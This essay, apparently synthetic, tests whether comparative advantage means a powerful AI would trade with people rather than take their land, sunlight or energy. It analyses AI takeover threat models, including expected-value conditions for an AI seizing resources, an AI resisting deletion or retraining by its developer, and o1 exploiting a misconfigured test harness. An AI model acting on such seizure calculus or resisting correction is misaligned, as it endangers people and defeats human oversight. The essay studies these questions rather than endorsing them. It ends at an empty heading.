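# Gains from trade versus gains from expropriation in arguments for peaceful AI–human trade

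## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain by trading even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set it out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to AI systems and people, arguing that even if AI systems outperform people at every task, the systems would do better by trading with people than by ignoring them. The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that some have taken this as a reason to trust powerful AIs. Whether it is also a reason to expect AI systems to leave people's land, energy and machines alone depends on what economists compared trade with and what they assumed about ownership.

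### A worked example

A producer has an absolute advantage in a good when it can make that good with fewer resources than another producer. It has a comparative advantage when it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it gives up. For example, a baker who spends an hour on buns gives up the hotdogs they could have made in that hour. A producer can have a comparative advantage in a good even if it makes that good more slowly than the other producer.

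In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it offers people little protection from advanced AI. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours of labour and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, each batch takes 10 hours, so Freedonia has the absolute advantage in both goods. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade (autarky), Freedonians work 26 hours (18 on hotdogs and 8 on buns) and Sylvanians work 50 (30 on hotdogs and 20 on buns).

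The opportunity costs differ, however. A Freedonian takes 36 minutes to make a hotdog and could bake 2.25 buns in that time. A Sylvanian takes an hour but could bake only 1.5 buns in that time. Making a hotdog therefore means giving up fewer buns in Sylvania than in Freedonia.

Suppose Freedonians spend 8 hours baking 30 extra buns and swap them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, while everyone eats the same amount of each food as before. Making those hotdogs at home would have taken Freedonians 9 hours, so they save one hour. Sylvanians spend 15 hours making the hotdogs they trade and receive buns that would have taken them 20 hours to make, so they save five hours.

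| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours for 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns given up per hotdog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Hours worked in autarky | 26 | 50 |
| Hours worked with trade | 25 | 45 |

These savings are the gains from trade, meaning what each country gets beyond what it would have had without trading. The countries swap two buns per hotdog, but any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would leave both better off. At 1.5 the Freedonians would get the whole gain, and at 2.25 the Sylvanians would. If the Sylvanians were slower at both goods by the same proportion, the two countries' opportunity costs would match and neither would gain from trading.

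Absolute advantage still affects pay. In the swap above, 15 hours of Sylvanian work exchange for 8 hours of Freedonian work. Anderson (2024), in *International Trade Theory*, finds the same pattern in an example where home workers produce both wheat and cheese faster than foreign workers. The foreign wage in that example has to settle between three-eighths and one-half of the home wage. If the two wages started out equal, home producers would undersell foreign ones in both goods. Foreign workers would then have no income to spend on imports, so wages would have to shift until foreign workers found work producing the good in which they have a comparative advantage. Anderson calls reasoning that overlooks this adjustment the "absolute advantage fallacy." It leads people to fear that a more productive country will drive another out of every market.

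In Ricardo's example, from Econlib's *On Foreign Trade*, a year's cloth takes the labour of 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, while the wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal does best to make wine and import cloth, even though it could make the cloth with less labour than England.

### Better off than in autarky

When economists conclude that trade makes both countries better off, they mean better off than in autarky, where the two countries in the example would work 26 and 50 hours. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online post written in response to Yudkowsky, argues that this comparison makes sense only if each party owns itself and so can choose to be left alone, which horses never could.

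*International Trade and the Principle of Comparative Advantage*, by the economist David Autor (2016), has an example that shows how much depends on being able to refuse a trade. As a graduate student, Autor wrote a paper with his adviser, Lawrence Katz, who was faster at every part of it. In Autor's stylised numbers, Katz needs 75 hours for the empirical work and 25 for the theory, while Autor needs 2,000 and 8,000. The paper is worth $10,000 to a sole author, or $5,000 to each of two co-authors. Working alone, Katz earns $100 an hour and Autor earns $1. If Katz does the theory and Autor does the empirical work, Katz earns $200 an hour and Autor earns $2.50.

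If they exchange those tasks, Katz earns $66.67 an hour and Autor about 63 cents. Both would have done better alone, so working together does not guarantee a gain. This arrangement doesn't happen because either man would refuse it. Autor includes this constraint in his general account of markets, where nobody ends up worse off than at the start because a person can always refuse to trade and consume her original endowment. An endowment is the land, energy, capital and labour that a party holds before any trade. In more recent slides, also titled *International trade and the principle of comparative advantage*, Autor (2024) attributes the benefit to free trade "among consenting nations".

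Part of the principle still holds when one side has no right to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to produce. The dictator would still gain by having the Portuguese make whatever they give up least to produce, because specialisation raises total output whoever gives the orders. But whether the Portuguese benefit would depend on the dictator's preferences, since their alternative to obeying is now death rather than self-sufficiency.

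Specialisation can raise total output, which requires only that opportunity costs differ. The further claim that each party receives at least what it would have had alone requires that each be free to decline to trade and keep its endowment. People would need this second claim to hold if they hoped to rely on comparative advantage for protection.

### Labour as the only input

Ricardo's arithmetic counts only labour, and so does Yudkowsky's. His Freedonia and Sylvania have no wheat fields, fuel or ovens, so if the Freedonians conquered Sylvania, all they could gain in the model would be the Sylvanians' forced labour. Because the model leaves out land, it cannot be used to work out whether Freedonians would do better to buy Sylvanian hotdogs or to take Sylvanian land and use it themselves. Workers in the model also cannot starve. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour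 continues to exist, whatever happens to the resources that keep people alive.

The labour-only model is a textbook simplification of Ricardo's chapter, which refers repeatedly to land and capital. Textbook versions also tend to leave out his observation that, since both goods take less labour in Portugal, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit if English capital and labour moved there and produced everything. He thought this did not happen because people dislike leaving home and because owners fear the "fancied or real insecurity of capital" that is not under their immediate control.

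In Ricardo's account, countries trade according to comparative advantage because their capital and workers mostly stay where they are. A party that could safely use its capital on someone else's territory falls outside the case he analysed.

### What later theorems assume about ownership

Later economists brought land and capital into the theory. In the factor proportions, or Heckscher–Ohlin, model, countries differ in their endowments, and each tends to export the goods that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance. Land and capital can be seized, but the economists who built these models took each country's holdings as given. In the general version that Anderson describes, producers maximise the national product "given the resource endowments", and the model leaves out the possibility that one country might enlarge its endowment at another's expense.

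The same is true of the best-known general proof. Samuelson's *The Gains from International Trade* (1939) set out to show that some trade is better than no trade, without relying on a labour theory of value. Its mathematical note assumes that the amounts of all productive factors are fixed and that a country pays for all its imports with exports. The second assumption rules out plunder and tribute, because both give a country goods it hasn't paid for.

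Samuelson's gains-from-trade theorem does not require production. Enke (1961), in *Trade Gains in the Short Run*, quotes his remark that it still applies if goods "fall from heaven in fixed amounts per unit time". It would not apply if a neighbour could take those goods first. Samuelson returned to the theorem in 1962, and others later proved it for more general economies, but the comparison was still between trade and autarky.

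The proof is short enough to show where ownership enters. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) gives a modern version for a country with a single household:

e(p, uᵃ) ≤ p·cᵃ = p·yᵃ ≤ r(p, v) = e(p, u)

Here p stands for prices under free trade and v for the household's endowment. In autarky the household consumes the bundle cᵃ, produces yᵃ and reaches well-being uᵃ; with trade it reaches u. The function e gives the least spending that achieves a given level of well-being, and r gives the most revenue the endowment can earn.

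From left to right, the household can regain its old well-being for at most the cost of its old bundle, because it could buy that bundle again. In autarky it consumed what it produced, so the bundle costs as much as the old output is worth. The endowment can earn at least that much, because it can still produce the old output. With balanced trade the household spends exactly what it earns, so it can afford its old level of well-being, and u is at least as high as uᵃ.

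The household has the same endowment v before and after trade opens, and it keeps everything it earns from v. If someone takes away part of v, the second inequality can fail, because a smaller endowment may not earn enough to buy the old bundle. The course notes also state that the proposition compares free trade only with autarky and does not rank different trading arrangements.

The guarantee is weaker when a country has many households, even if property is secure. In the notes' example, a household owns a special metal that sells at a high price until the country begins to trade with another where the metal is plentiful. That household may lose from trade. The government could compensate it with a transfer large enough that it could still afford its autarky bundle, and the notes prove that a full set of such transfers would pay for itself. But the government would have to know what every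 household consumed in autarky, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would make the transfers. A country's gain from trade is therefore a gain on average, or for everyone if the winners compensate the losers.

### When ownership is not secure

Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011), in *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, point out that trade theorists since Ricardo have generally assumed that property rights are "perfectly defined and costlessly enforced". They consider this assumption untenable between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their claims, and they work out what happens without it.

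In one model, two small, identical countries dispute land that holds oil. Each divides its labour between making butter and guns, and its share of the disputed land equals its share of the guns. Each country then either consumes its own oil and butter or trades them on a world market whose prices it cannot influence. A higher world price for oil makes the land more valuable, so both countries arm more heavily.

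The effect can be large. Suppose that all the land, one unit in total, is in dispute, that each country has one unit of labour, and that people spend equally on oil and butter. By the chapter's formulas, each country puts a third of its labour into guns in autarky. If both open to trade at a world oil price 50% above the autarky price, each puts half its labour into guns and ends up about 8% worse off than in autarky, because the loss from extra arming outweighs the gains from trade.

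*Trade and insecure resources*, a later journal article by Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2015), again finds that autarky can be better than free trade for one or all of the rival states. Free trade is still always an equilibrium in that model, so no state would gain by being the only one to stop trading.

These models are a limited guide to AI. The countries in the 2011 example are equals that trade with the rest of the world, whereas the arguments about AI concern a strong party that would trade with a weak one. But the example does show that without secure ownership, trade may not be better than autarky.

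A strong party that meets a weaker one faces three outcomes. In autarky, each lives on its own endowment. Under trade, each keeps its endowment and exchanges only what it chooses to. Under seizure, or expropriation, the stronger party takes some or all of the weaker one's endowment without agreed payment. The theorem of comparative advantage shows that, if ownership is secure, both parties do at least as well under trade as in autarky. It does not compare seizure with the other two, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that the stronger party may gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who live on it.

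## The objection that seizure can pay more than trade

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated the objection with a numerical example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* (2013). A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same amount to make a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it has a vast absolute advantage in both. But the person gives up one hamburger to make a video, while the AI gives up four, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos.

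Suppose the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person uses 10,000 joules to make the video, half of what making two hamburgers would take. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video, so it saves 10 joules.

If the AI instead took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos for each one it lost by not trading. Even at the lowest price the person would accept, one hamburger per video, trade would save the AI only 15 joules. Armstrong concludes that the AI would rather trade with the person than ignore them, but would "much, much prefer to dispossess" them.

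He also considers why the same reasoning doesn't lead nations to invade each other constantly. Few nations are better than another at everything, and none by this much. Most of a nation's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would struggle to use, and the invader would bear the costs of war as well.

### When seizure pays

An attempt at seizure can fail, so an AI would have to weigh the prize against what it might lose. Let E be the AI's own stake, R the yield of the seized resources in its hands, G its gain from trade and p its chance of success. If failure costs the AI everything, an attempt leaves it with E + R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Trade leaves it with E + G for certain. On average, seizure pays when

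p(E + R) > E + G

which means that p has to exceed (E + G)/(E + R).

Armstrong imagines a person who can make 100 videos a day, in a universe that lasts one day. The person has a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000 videos. Armstrong writes that the AI would try to grab the person's resources even with "one chance in fifty thousand" of succeeding. At those odds, an attempt would gain the AI one video on average, which is worth 20 joules to the AI.

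That leaves out the trade the AI would lose. Buying 100 videos would save it 1,000 joules, 50 times the attempt's average gain. At Armstrong's odds, the AI would therefore do better to trade, unless it could keep trading as before after a failed attempt.

Counting the lost trade, an AI with no stake of its own breaks even on seizure if its chance of success is 1,000/1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. If it would also lose a million joules of its own by failing, the break-even chance rises to 1,001,000/2,000,000, or just over 1 in 2. The table lists the break-even chances for other stakes.

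| AI's own stake (joules) | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| 10,000,000 | 90.9% |
| 100,000,000 | 99.0% |

Gains from trade barely affect these results. Without them, the figure in each row would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. An AI with a large stake holds back from seizure because it might lose that stake, and it would hold back almost as much if the person had nothing to sell.

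The AI's efficiency also matters less than Armstrong suggests. He argues that a more efficient AI would rebel with an even lower chance of success. This is true if the AI has nothing to lose. If it could make everything with half the energy, trade would save it half as much, and its break-even chance of success would fall to 1 in 2,000. But for an AI with a million joules at stake, the same improvement lowers the break-even chance only from 50.05% to 50.025%.

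Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that when an AI could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity, the likelihood of aggression depends on how the AI's expected utility from cooperation compares with its expected utility from conflict. A lower chance of success makes such an AI less dangerous if it attacks and gives it less reason to attack.

The test assumes that every joule is equally valuable to the AI, but an AI might care less about extra energy the more it had. If it valued energy in proportion to the square root of the amount, the AI with a million joules at stake would need about a 71% chance of success. The test also assumes that the AI loses everything if it fails. If it could expect to keep part of its stake, it would accept worse odds.

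### The sunlight argument

If the AI is certain to succeed, its own stake no longer affects the test, and seizure is better for it than trade whenever R is greater than G. Yudkowsky has this kind of AI in mind. His essay responds to the claim that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He attributes this claim to effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

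Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that built a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures its light, would have to leave a small hole to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone is no reason for him to give it away. Similarly, a superintelligence could easily spare the light, but leaving the hole would give it slightly less energy for its other goals.

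To buy their sunlight from a superintelligence, people would have to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares the trade to selling Arnault a single cookie for $77. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to buy one more cheaply elsewhere.

Earth's share of sunlight is so small that the AI would also gain little by taking it. Suppose an AI already had the rest of the Sun's output and would lose all of it if the seizure failed. Even if it gained nothing from trade, seizing Earth's share would be worth the risk only if the chance of failure were below about 1 in 2.2 billion. The sunlight argument therefore applies to an AI that people have almost no ability to harm.

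Such an AI may be possible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely AI is to kill everyone. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that he thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

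The argument also depends on the AI wanting more energy, however much it already has. Yudkowsky expects at least one superintelligence to be like this, because companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

His evidence from an actual system is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured part of the testing system and used it to start a new copy that printed the answer. This shows that o1 persisted with a task it had been given, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's light. The commercial argument is stronger, because only one developer needs to build a more ambitious AI.

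Yudkowsky presents all this partly as a list of things that Ricardo's law does not imply. The pseudonymous blogger Sherrinford, in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, agrees with the list but worries that it will confuse readers about what the law covers. Sherrinford argues that comparative advantage does not apply to these cases, rather than failing in them, because the weaker side cannot choose to be left alone. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, as the theorem implies, and still gain more by taking their land.

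Sherrinford adds that even if people could use the sunlight better than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to work, like the dictator of England in the same post. Their productivity might then give it a reason to keep them alive, but not a reason to respect their property.

### An AI with slight regard for people

The main reply to the sunlight argument is that if sparing people takes so small a share of an AI's resources, an AI that cared about them even slightly might do it. Christiano made this reply to Soares, who had argued that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares wrote that such an AI could harvest both the Sun and life on Earth. He added that it would want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, and that it would take people apart instead of trading with them once it could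 turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

Christiano guessed that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from speed, since keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's industrial growth by about a month. Because the gain is so small, he argued, even a tiny preference for people to live or die would matter more than the resources.

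He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or helping aliens. The researcher Carl Shulman largely agreed with him in the same discussion. On the danger of a rival superintelligence, Shulman replied that even several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

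The seizure test can also account for an AI that cares slightly about people. Let K be the most the AI would give up to let people keep what they have. If seizure is certain to succeed, the AI would prefer seizure to trade only when R is greater than G + K. Since R is such a small part of what the AI could have, a small K might be enough to prevent seizure.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) tries to estimate how likely this is. He assumes that misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers do not want, have already taken nearly all power. Keeping people alive would then take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. They might care about people, or they might be offered something in return by others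 who do, such as aliens they meet later.

Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss. They might be racing each other to expand, so that any AI that stopped to protect people would fall far behind. Or they might never act on such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

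A takeover could still kill many people, and slight regard for humans would do little to prevent that. If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, including deaths during the takeover, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The numbers are useful mainly for showing which premises his conclusion depends on.

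Whether an AI would spare humans depends partly on the form its regard for them takes. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes, who gives at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, imagines an AI that counts each human killed as a loss of 1 unit and values a star at 1,000 units. To avoid killing 8 billion people, that AI would give up 8 million stars. If it could eventually reach a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, which is more than 10,000 times as many stars as it would give up. This AI would therefore give up the solar system to spare people, but not a billionth of its resources.

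Christiano's and Greenblatt's reply therefore works best for an AI that would give up a small share of its resources no matter how large the total became. People sometimes think about charity this way, but an AI might not. Greenblatt allows for this, saying that the AI's exact preferences determine whether a small motivation is enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would come to care about people just because its training data mentions human wishes so often. Even if it did, they expect its other preferences would distort that care. Conservationists might remove the parasites that cause the most suffering in nature if they could, and an AI that cared about humanity might likewise want to edit people.

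Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways an AI could devote a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want" and still produce a bad outcome. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

Their objection seems stronger against the hope that people would flourish than against the hope that people would survive, since several of their examples leave people alive. The two sides are also closer than they appear. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing the people who exist now.

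Even if the reply succeeds, it does little to support the argument from trade. An AI that kept people alive out of regard for them would do so whether or not they had anything to sell. It could also take almost everything they own. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very slight regard might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

An AI could keep people alive with far less energy than it would give up by leaving them their sunlight. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food would take more. An AI might care enough about people to supply that energy and still take the rest of the sunlight.

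### What the objection leaves unproved

The objection shows only that seizure can pay more than trade. Armstrong says that an AI would hold back if its motivation were "properly structured", or if it expected to lose more over time by attempting a seizure. He also accepts that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people if guarantees already protect them, but he claims that comparative advantage adds nothing to those guarantees.

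Yudkowsky also limits his claim, saying that the comparison with Arnault refutes only the idea that superintelligences will spare people because the solar system is large. He treats whether AIs will care about people as a separate question and answers it with other arguments. A reader could accept his argument about sunlight and still expect developers to build AIs that care about people.

Armstrong's numbers also depend on the person selling only videos, when they could sell their energy instead. If they used their million joules to make 100 videos, they would get 200 hamburgers in exchange. The AI could offer them 250 hamburgers for the energy. Making the hamburgers would take 1,250 joules, leaving the AI with a net gain of 998,750 joules. The person would be better off than if they had made videos, and the AI would gain nearly as much as it could by seizure.

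When an AI with no stake of its own could only buy videos, seizure needed just a 1 in 1,000 chance of success to match trade. When the AI can buy the energy itself, seizure needs a chance of nearly 99.9%. So if an AI could make far better use of someone's resources, that is a reason to expect it to want them, but it might buy them instead of seizing them.

People may be unable to sell a resource they need to live, such as sunlight, unless the buyer provides a substitute. An AI certain of success would still come out 1,250 joules ahead by taking the energy. It would buy the energy only if it cared enough about the seller, or if seizure had some other disadvantage that outweighed the price.

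## The case that repeated trade outweighs a single seizure

A party that destroys its trading partner loses all later trade with it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that the prospect of this loss could keep the peace between people and AIs whose goals conflict. Their article is the fullest argument for peaceful trade that compares trade with attack, a comparison that is missing from the theorem of comparative advantage.

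The argument concerns AIs that are at least partly misaligned, can plan ahead and have "moderate power", meaning roughly human ability with a wide margin either way. Such an AI might defeat humanity, but it might also lose.

### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which a developer owns its AI and may delete, retrain or replace it, and courts and police would back the developer. A developer also has good reason to replace a misaligned AI, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has reason to resist. Limited resistance would be dangerous for the AI, since killing one chief executive to avoid being shut down would bring reprisals from everyone else.

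Each side in the model therefore has two options. It can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace preserves 6,000 units of value. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 of them and gives the attacker the rest, while an attack by both sides destroys 4,000. These payoffs already account for the cost of weapons, the damage from fighting and the risk of defeat.

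If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, even though peace would give each of them 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions about payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind to escape.

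### Why they propose contracts

Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, humans respect this right but still make the AIs work mostly for human purposes. Humans then get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500, more than the AIs would get by fighting.

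However, this arrangement fails if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so 3,999 is not enough to satisfy both. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since whatever the right gave them would come out of the humans' share.

A contract not to attack would also fail because nobody could enforce it. If an AI broke the contract by destroying humanity, there would be no court to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. The AI would likewise be unable to bring a claim if humans broke the contract by destroying it.

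Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts instead. They illustrate the benefit with a buyer and a seller who each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without a contract, either could cheat the other and get 5, leaving the victim with nothing, so neither would risk trading. If a court can make the cheat pay the victim, cheating leaves each with 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

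An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine for people in exchange for computing power. The two sides could then make another deal, and each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce. But under present law, the people trading with the AI could break their promises to it without penalty, and its owner could take whatever it earned.

Contract rights alone would be of little use to AIs. They would also need property rights, to keep their earnings, and the right to bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harms such as theft or damage. Without these rights, people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. The article cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized its victims' assets and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business in Portugal.

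Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, all of which corporations already have. They would not give AIs the right to reproduce, the right to improve themselves or comprehensive privacy rights, because AIs could use these to gain power quickly or hide their capabilities.

### How trade passes 5,000

The article then combines the two games. In each round, both sides can attack or trade. If both trade, each gets 3 and they play again. If either attacks, play ends with the payoffs from the first game. After 1,667 rounds, a side that has only traded has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. If trade can continue indefinitely, its total value has no limit.

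As evidence that commerce discourages violence, the paper cites studies of Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade, and trade between states.

Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 10,000 to an AI, the AI does better to trade unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, a chance of just over 9% is enough to make attacking better. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. At that stage people could force the AIs to work for them, so choosing to trade would mean giving something up, which would make it a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

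The model also makes peace look more secure than it is by assuming that an attacker's total is 5,000 whenever it attacks. An AI that had already earned 4,500 by trading would therefore gain only 500 by attacking, as though the attack wiped out its earlier profits. It seems more natural to assume the AI would keep them. Trade would also have made people richer, so there would be more to take.

If an attacker keeps its earnings from past trade, that trade does not deter an attack. In every round, the AI chooses between 5,000 now and 3 in each round still to come. Trade is therefore worth more than seizure only if at least 1,667 rounds remain, however many peaceful rounds have already passed.

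The formal proof in the article's appendix uses a game of three rounds. In each round, trade is worth 4 to each side, a one-sided attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and a mutual attack is worth 2 to each. Trading in all three rounds gives each side 12, so the article concludes that both will trade. But if attackers keep their earnings, an AI that has earned 8 in the first two rounds can finish with 18 by attacking alone in the third. Both sides would therefore attack in the third round. Since both can foresee this, each does better to attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first.

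According to a footnote in the paper, cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. That condition is essential once attackers can keep what they have earned.

### Discounting and the end of trade

The figure of 1,667 rounds treats a payoff in the distant future as equal to the same payoff today. In another footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight, would in general only increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for a fraction d less than the one before, endless trade is worth

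3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

This is more than 5,000 only if d is less than 0.0006, or 0.06% per round. At any higher discount rate, the total gains from trade never reach 5,000, however long trade lasts.

| Discount per round | Present value of endless trade | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 2,311 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 3,583 |
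| 0.06% | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Never |

Whether 0.06% is a demanding limit depends on how long a round lasts. In episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Salib describes humans and AIs choosing between war and trade every day. With daily rounds, 1,667 rounds take about four and a half years, and the limit is about 20% a year, which many investors would meet. With yearly rounds, the limit is 0.06% a year, which hardly any investor would meet.

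The payoffs are only illustrative, so measuring the gain from a seizure in years of trade may be more useful. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year values endless trade at about 20 times its annual gain, so it would prefer a single seizure worth more than that.

The same arithmetic applies to the risk that trade will end. Suppose an AI does not discount the future but thinks there is some chance each round that trade will stop for good. It can expect more than 5,000 from trade only if that chance is below 0.06% per round, or about 20% a year if rounds are daily.

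Filan asked how worried people should be that each side would want to strike first, or that trade would make AIs better at war. Salib answered "medium worried". He agreed that if both sides could see that trade would soon stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now, though an end two million years away might make no difference. Filan then suggested that both sides might foresee an end to trade because AIs may improve faster than people, until they are so strong that they have no reason to leave people anything. Salib replied that it is hard to tell how capable AIs would have to become before trade stopped being worthwhile.

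Salib also told Filan that the model is very simple and assumes no discount rate, which would be false in the real world. He hoped that specialists in computational game theory would work out when the argument holds.

### When seized resources keep paying

A larger difficulty is that the model counts gains from trade in every round but gains from an attack only once, even though much of what an AI might seize would also keep producing gains. Land can produce a crop every year, and sunlight arrives every day.

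Suppose an AI loses 1,000 in a war but then gets 4 per round from the resources it seizes, compared with 3 from trade. After 1,000 rounds, the extra income has made up for the loss, and the AI is ahead from then on. Attacking is therefore better for the AI than continuing to trade only if it discounts the future by less than 0.1% per round.

In this example, patience favours attack because the AI bears the losses from war only once and benefits in every later round. In Salib and Goldstein's model, patience favours trade because the prize from an attack comes only once.

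More generally, let t be the AI's income per round from trade, s its income per round from seized resources and C the one-off cost of war. Attacking is better when

(s − t)/d > C

If trade brings in at least as much per round as the seized resources would, no amount of patience makes war worthwhile, but if the resources would bring in more, a sufficiently patient AI will attack. The original model is more accurate for resources that are soon used up or out of date, such as fuel or computer chips, and fits land and sunlight poorly.

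In Armstrong's example of a one-day universe, the AI could take a million joules from a person or save 1,000 joules by buying their videos. If the person received another million joules every day, the AI would choose between a million joules a day and 1,000 a day. Seizure would still be worth 1,000 times as much as trade after a million days.

Humans face the same temptation. A company that deletes a misaligned AI can run a more obedient system on the freed computers and keep everything it produces in every later round, whereas trade with the old one meant sharing the gains. Salib and Goldstein use this motive to explain why humans would attack in the first game, but in the combined game they treat an attack by humans as a single payoff too.

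### If 5,000 already includes the future

The best defence of the model is that 5,000 represents the present value of everything an attacker would ever get from victory, so the model does not leave out later income from seized resources. This reading fits the first game well. The 3,000 that each side gets in peace seems to stand for its whole future, since the alternative is permanent defeat.

But then the figure of 5,000 cannot stay the same while the value of trade grows. Suppose again that seized resources yield 4 per round and trade yields 3. At a discount of 0.1% per round, the resources are worth 4,000 and trade is worth 3,000. At 0.01%, they are worth 40,000 and 30,000. A more patient AI values both more highly, in the same proportion, so repetition alone no longer gives trade an advantage.

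In another respect, the defence makes peace easier to achieve than the paper suggests. An AI that trades also keeps its own resources, which are worth 3,000 to it in peace even without trade. Its gains from trade therefore need to exceed only 2,000, the difference between 3,000 and 5,000.

The seizure test in the previous section therefore still applies. The AI's own stake is worth 3,000 and a one-sided attack adds 2,000 after allowing for the costs and risks, so peace is better if the gains from trade are larger than 2,000. Whether they are depends on how much people have to offer and how much an AI could do with their resources, and can't be determined from the number of rounds.

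Salib and Goldstein might reply that trade creates new value, whereas an attacker takes a share of "the limited value that exists today". In their model, peace is worth 6,000 to the two sides together without trade and more than 10,000 with it. However, an AI could also create new value with what it seized, for example by using a factory to build more factories. The reply works only if what people contribute through trade is worth more to the AI than what it could build with their resources.

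### When people have little left to sell

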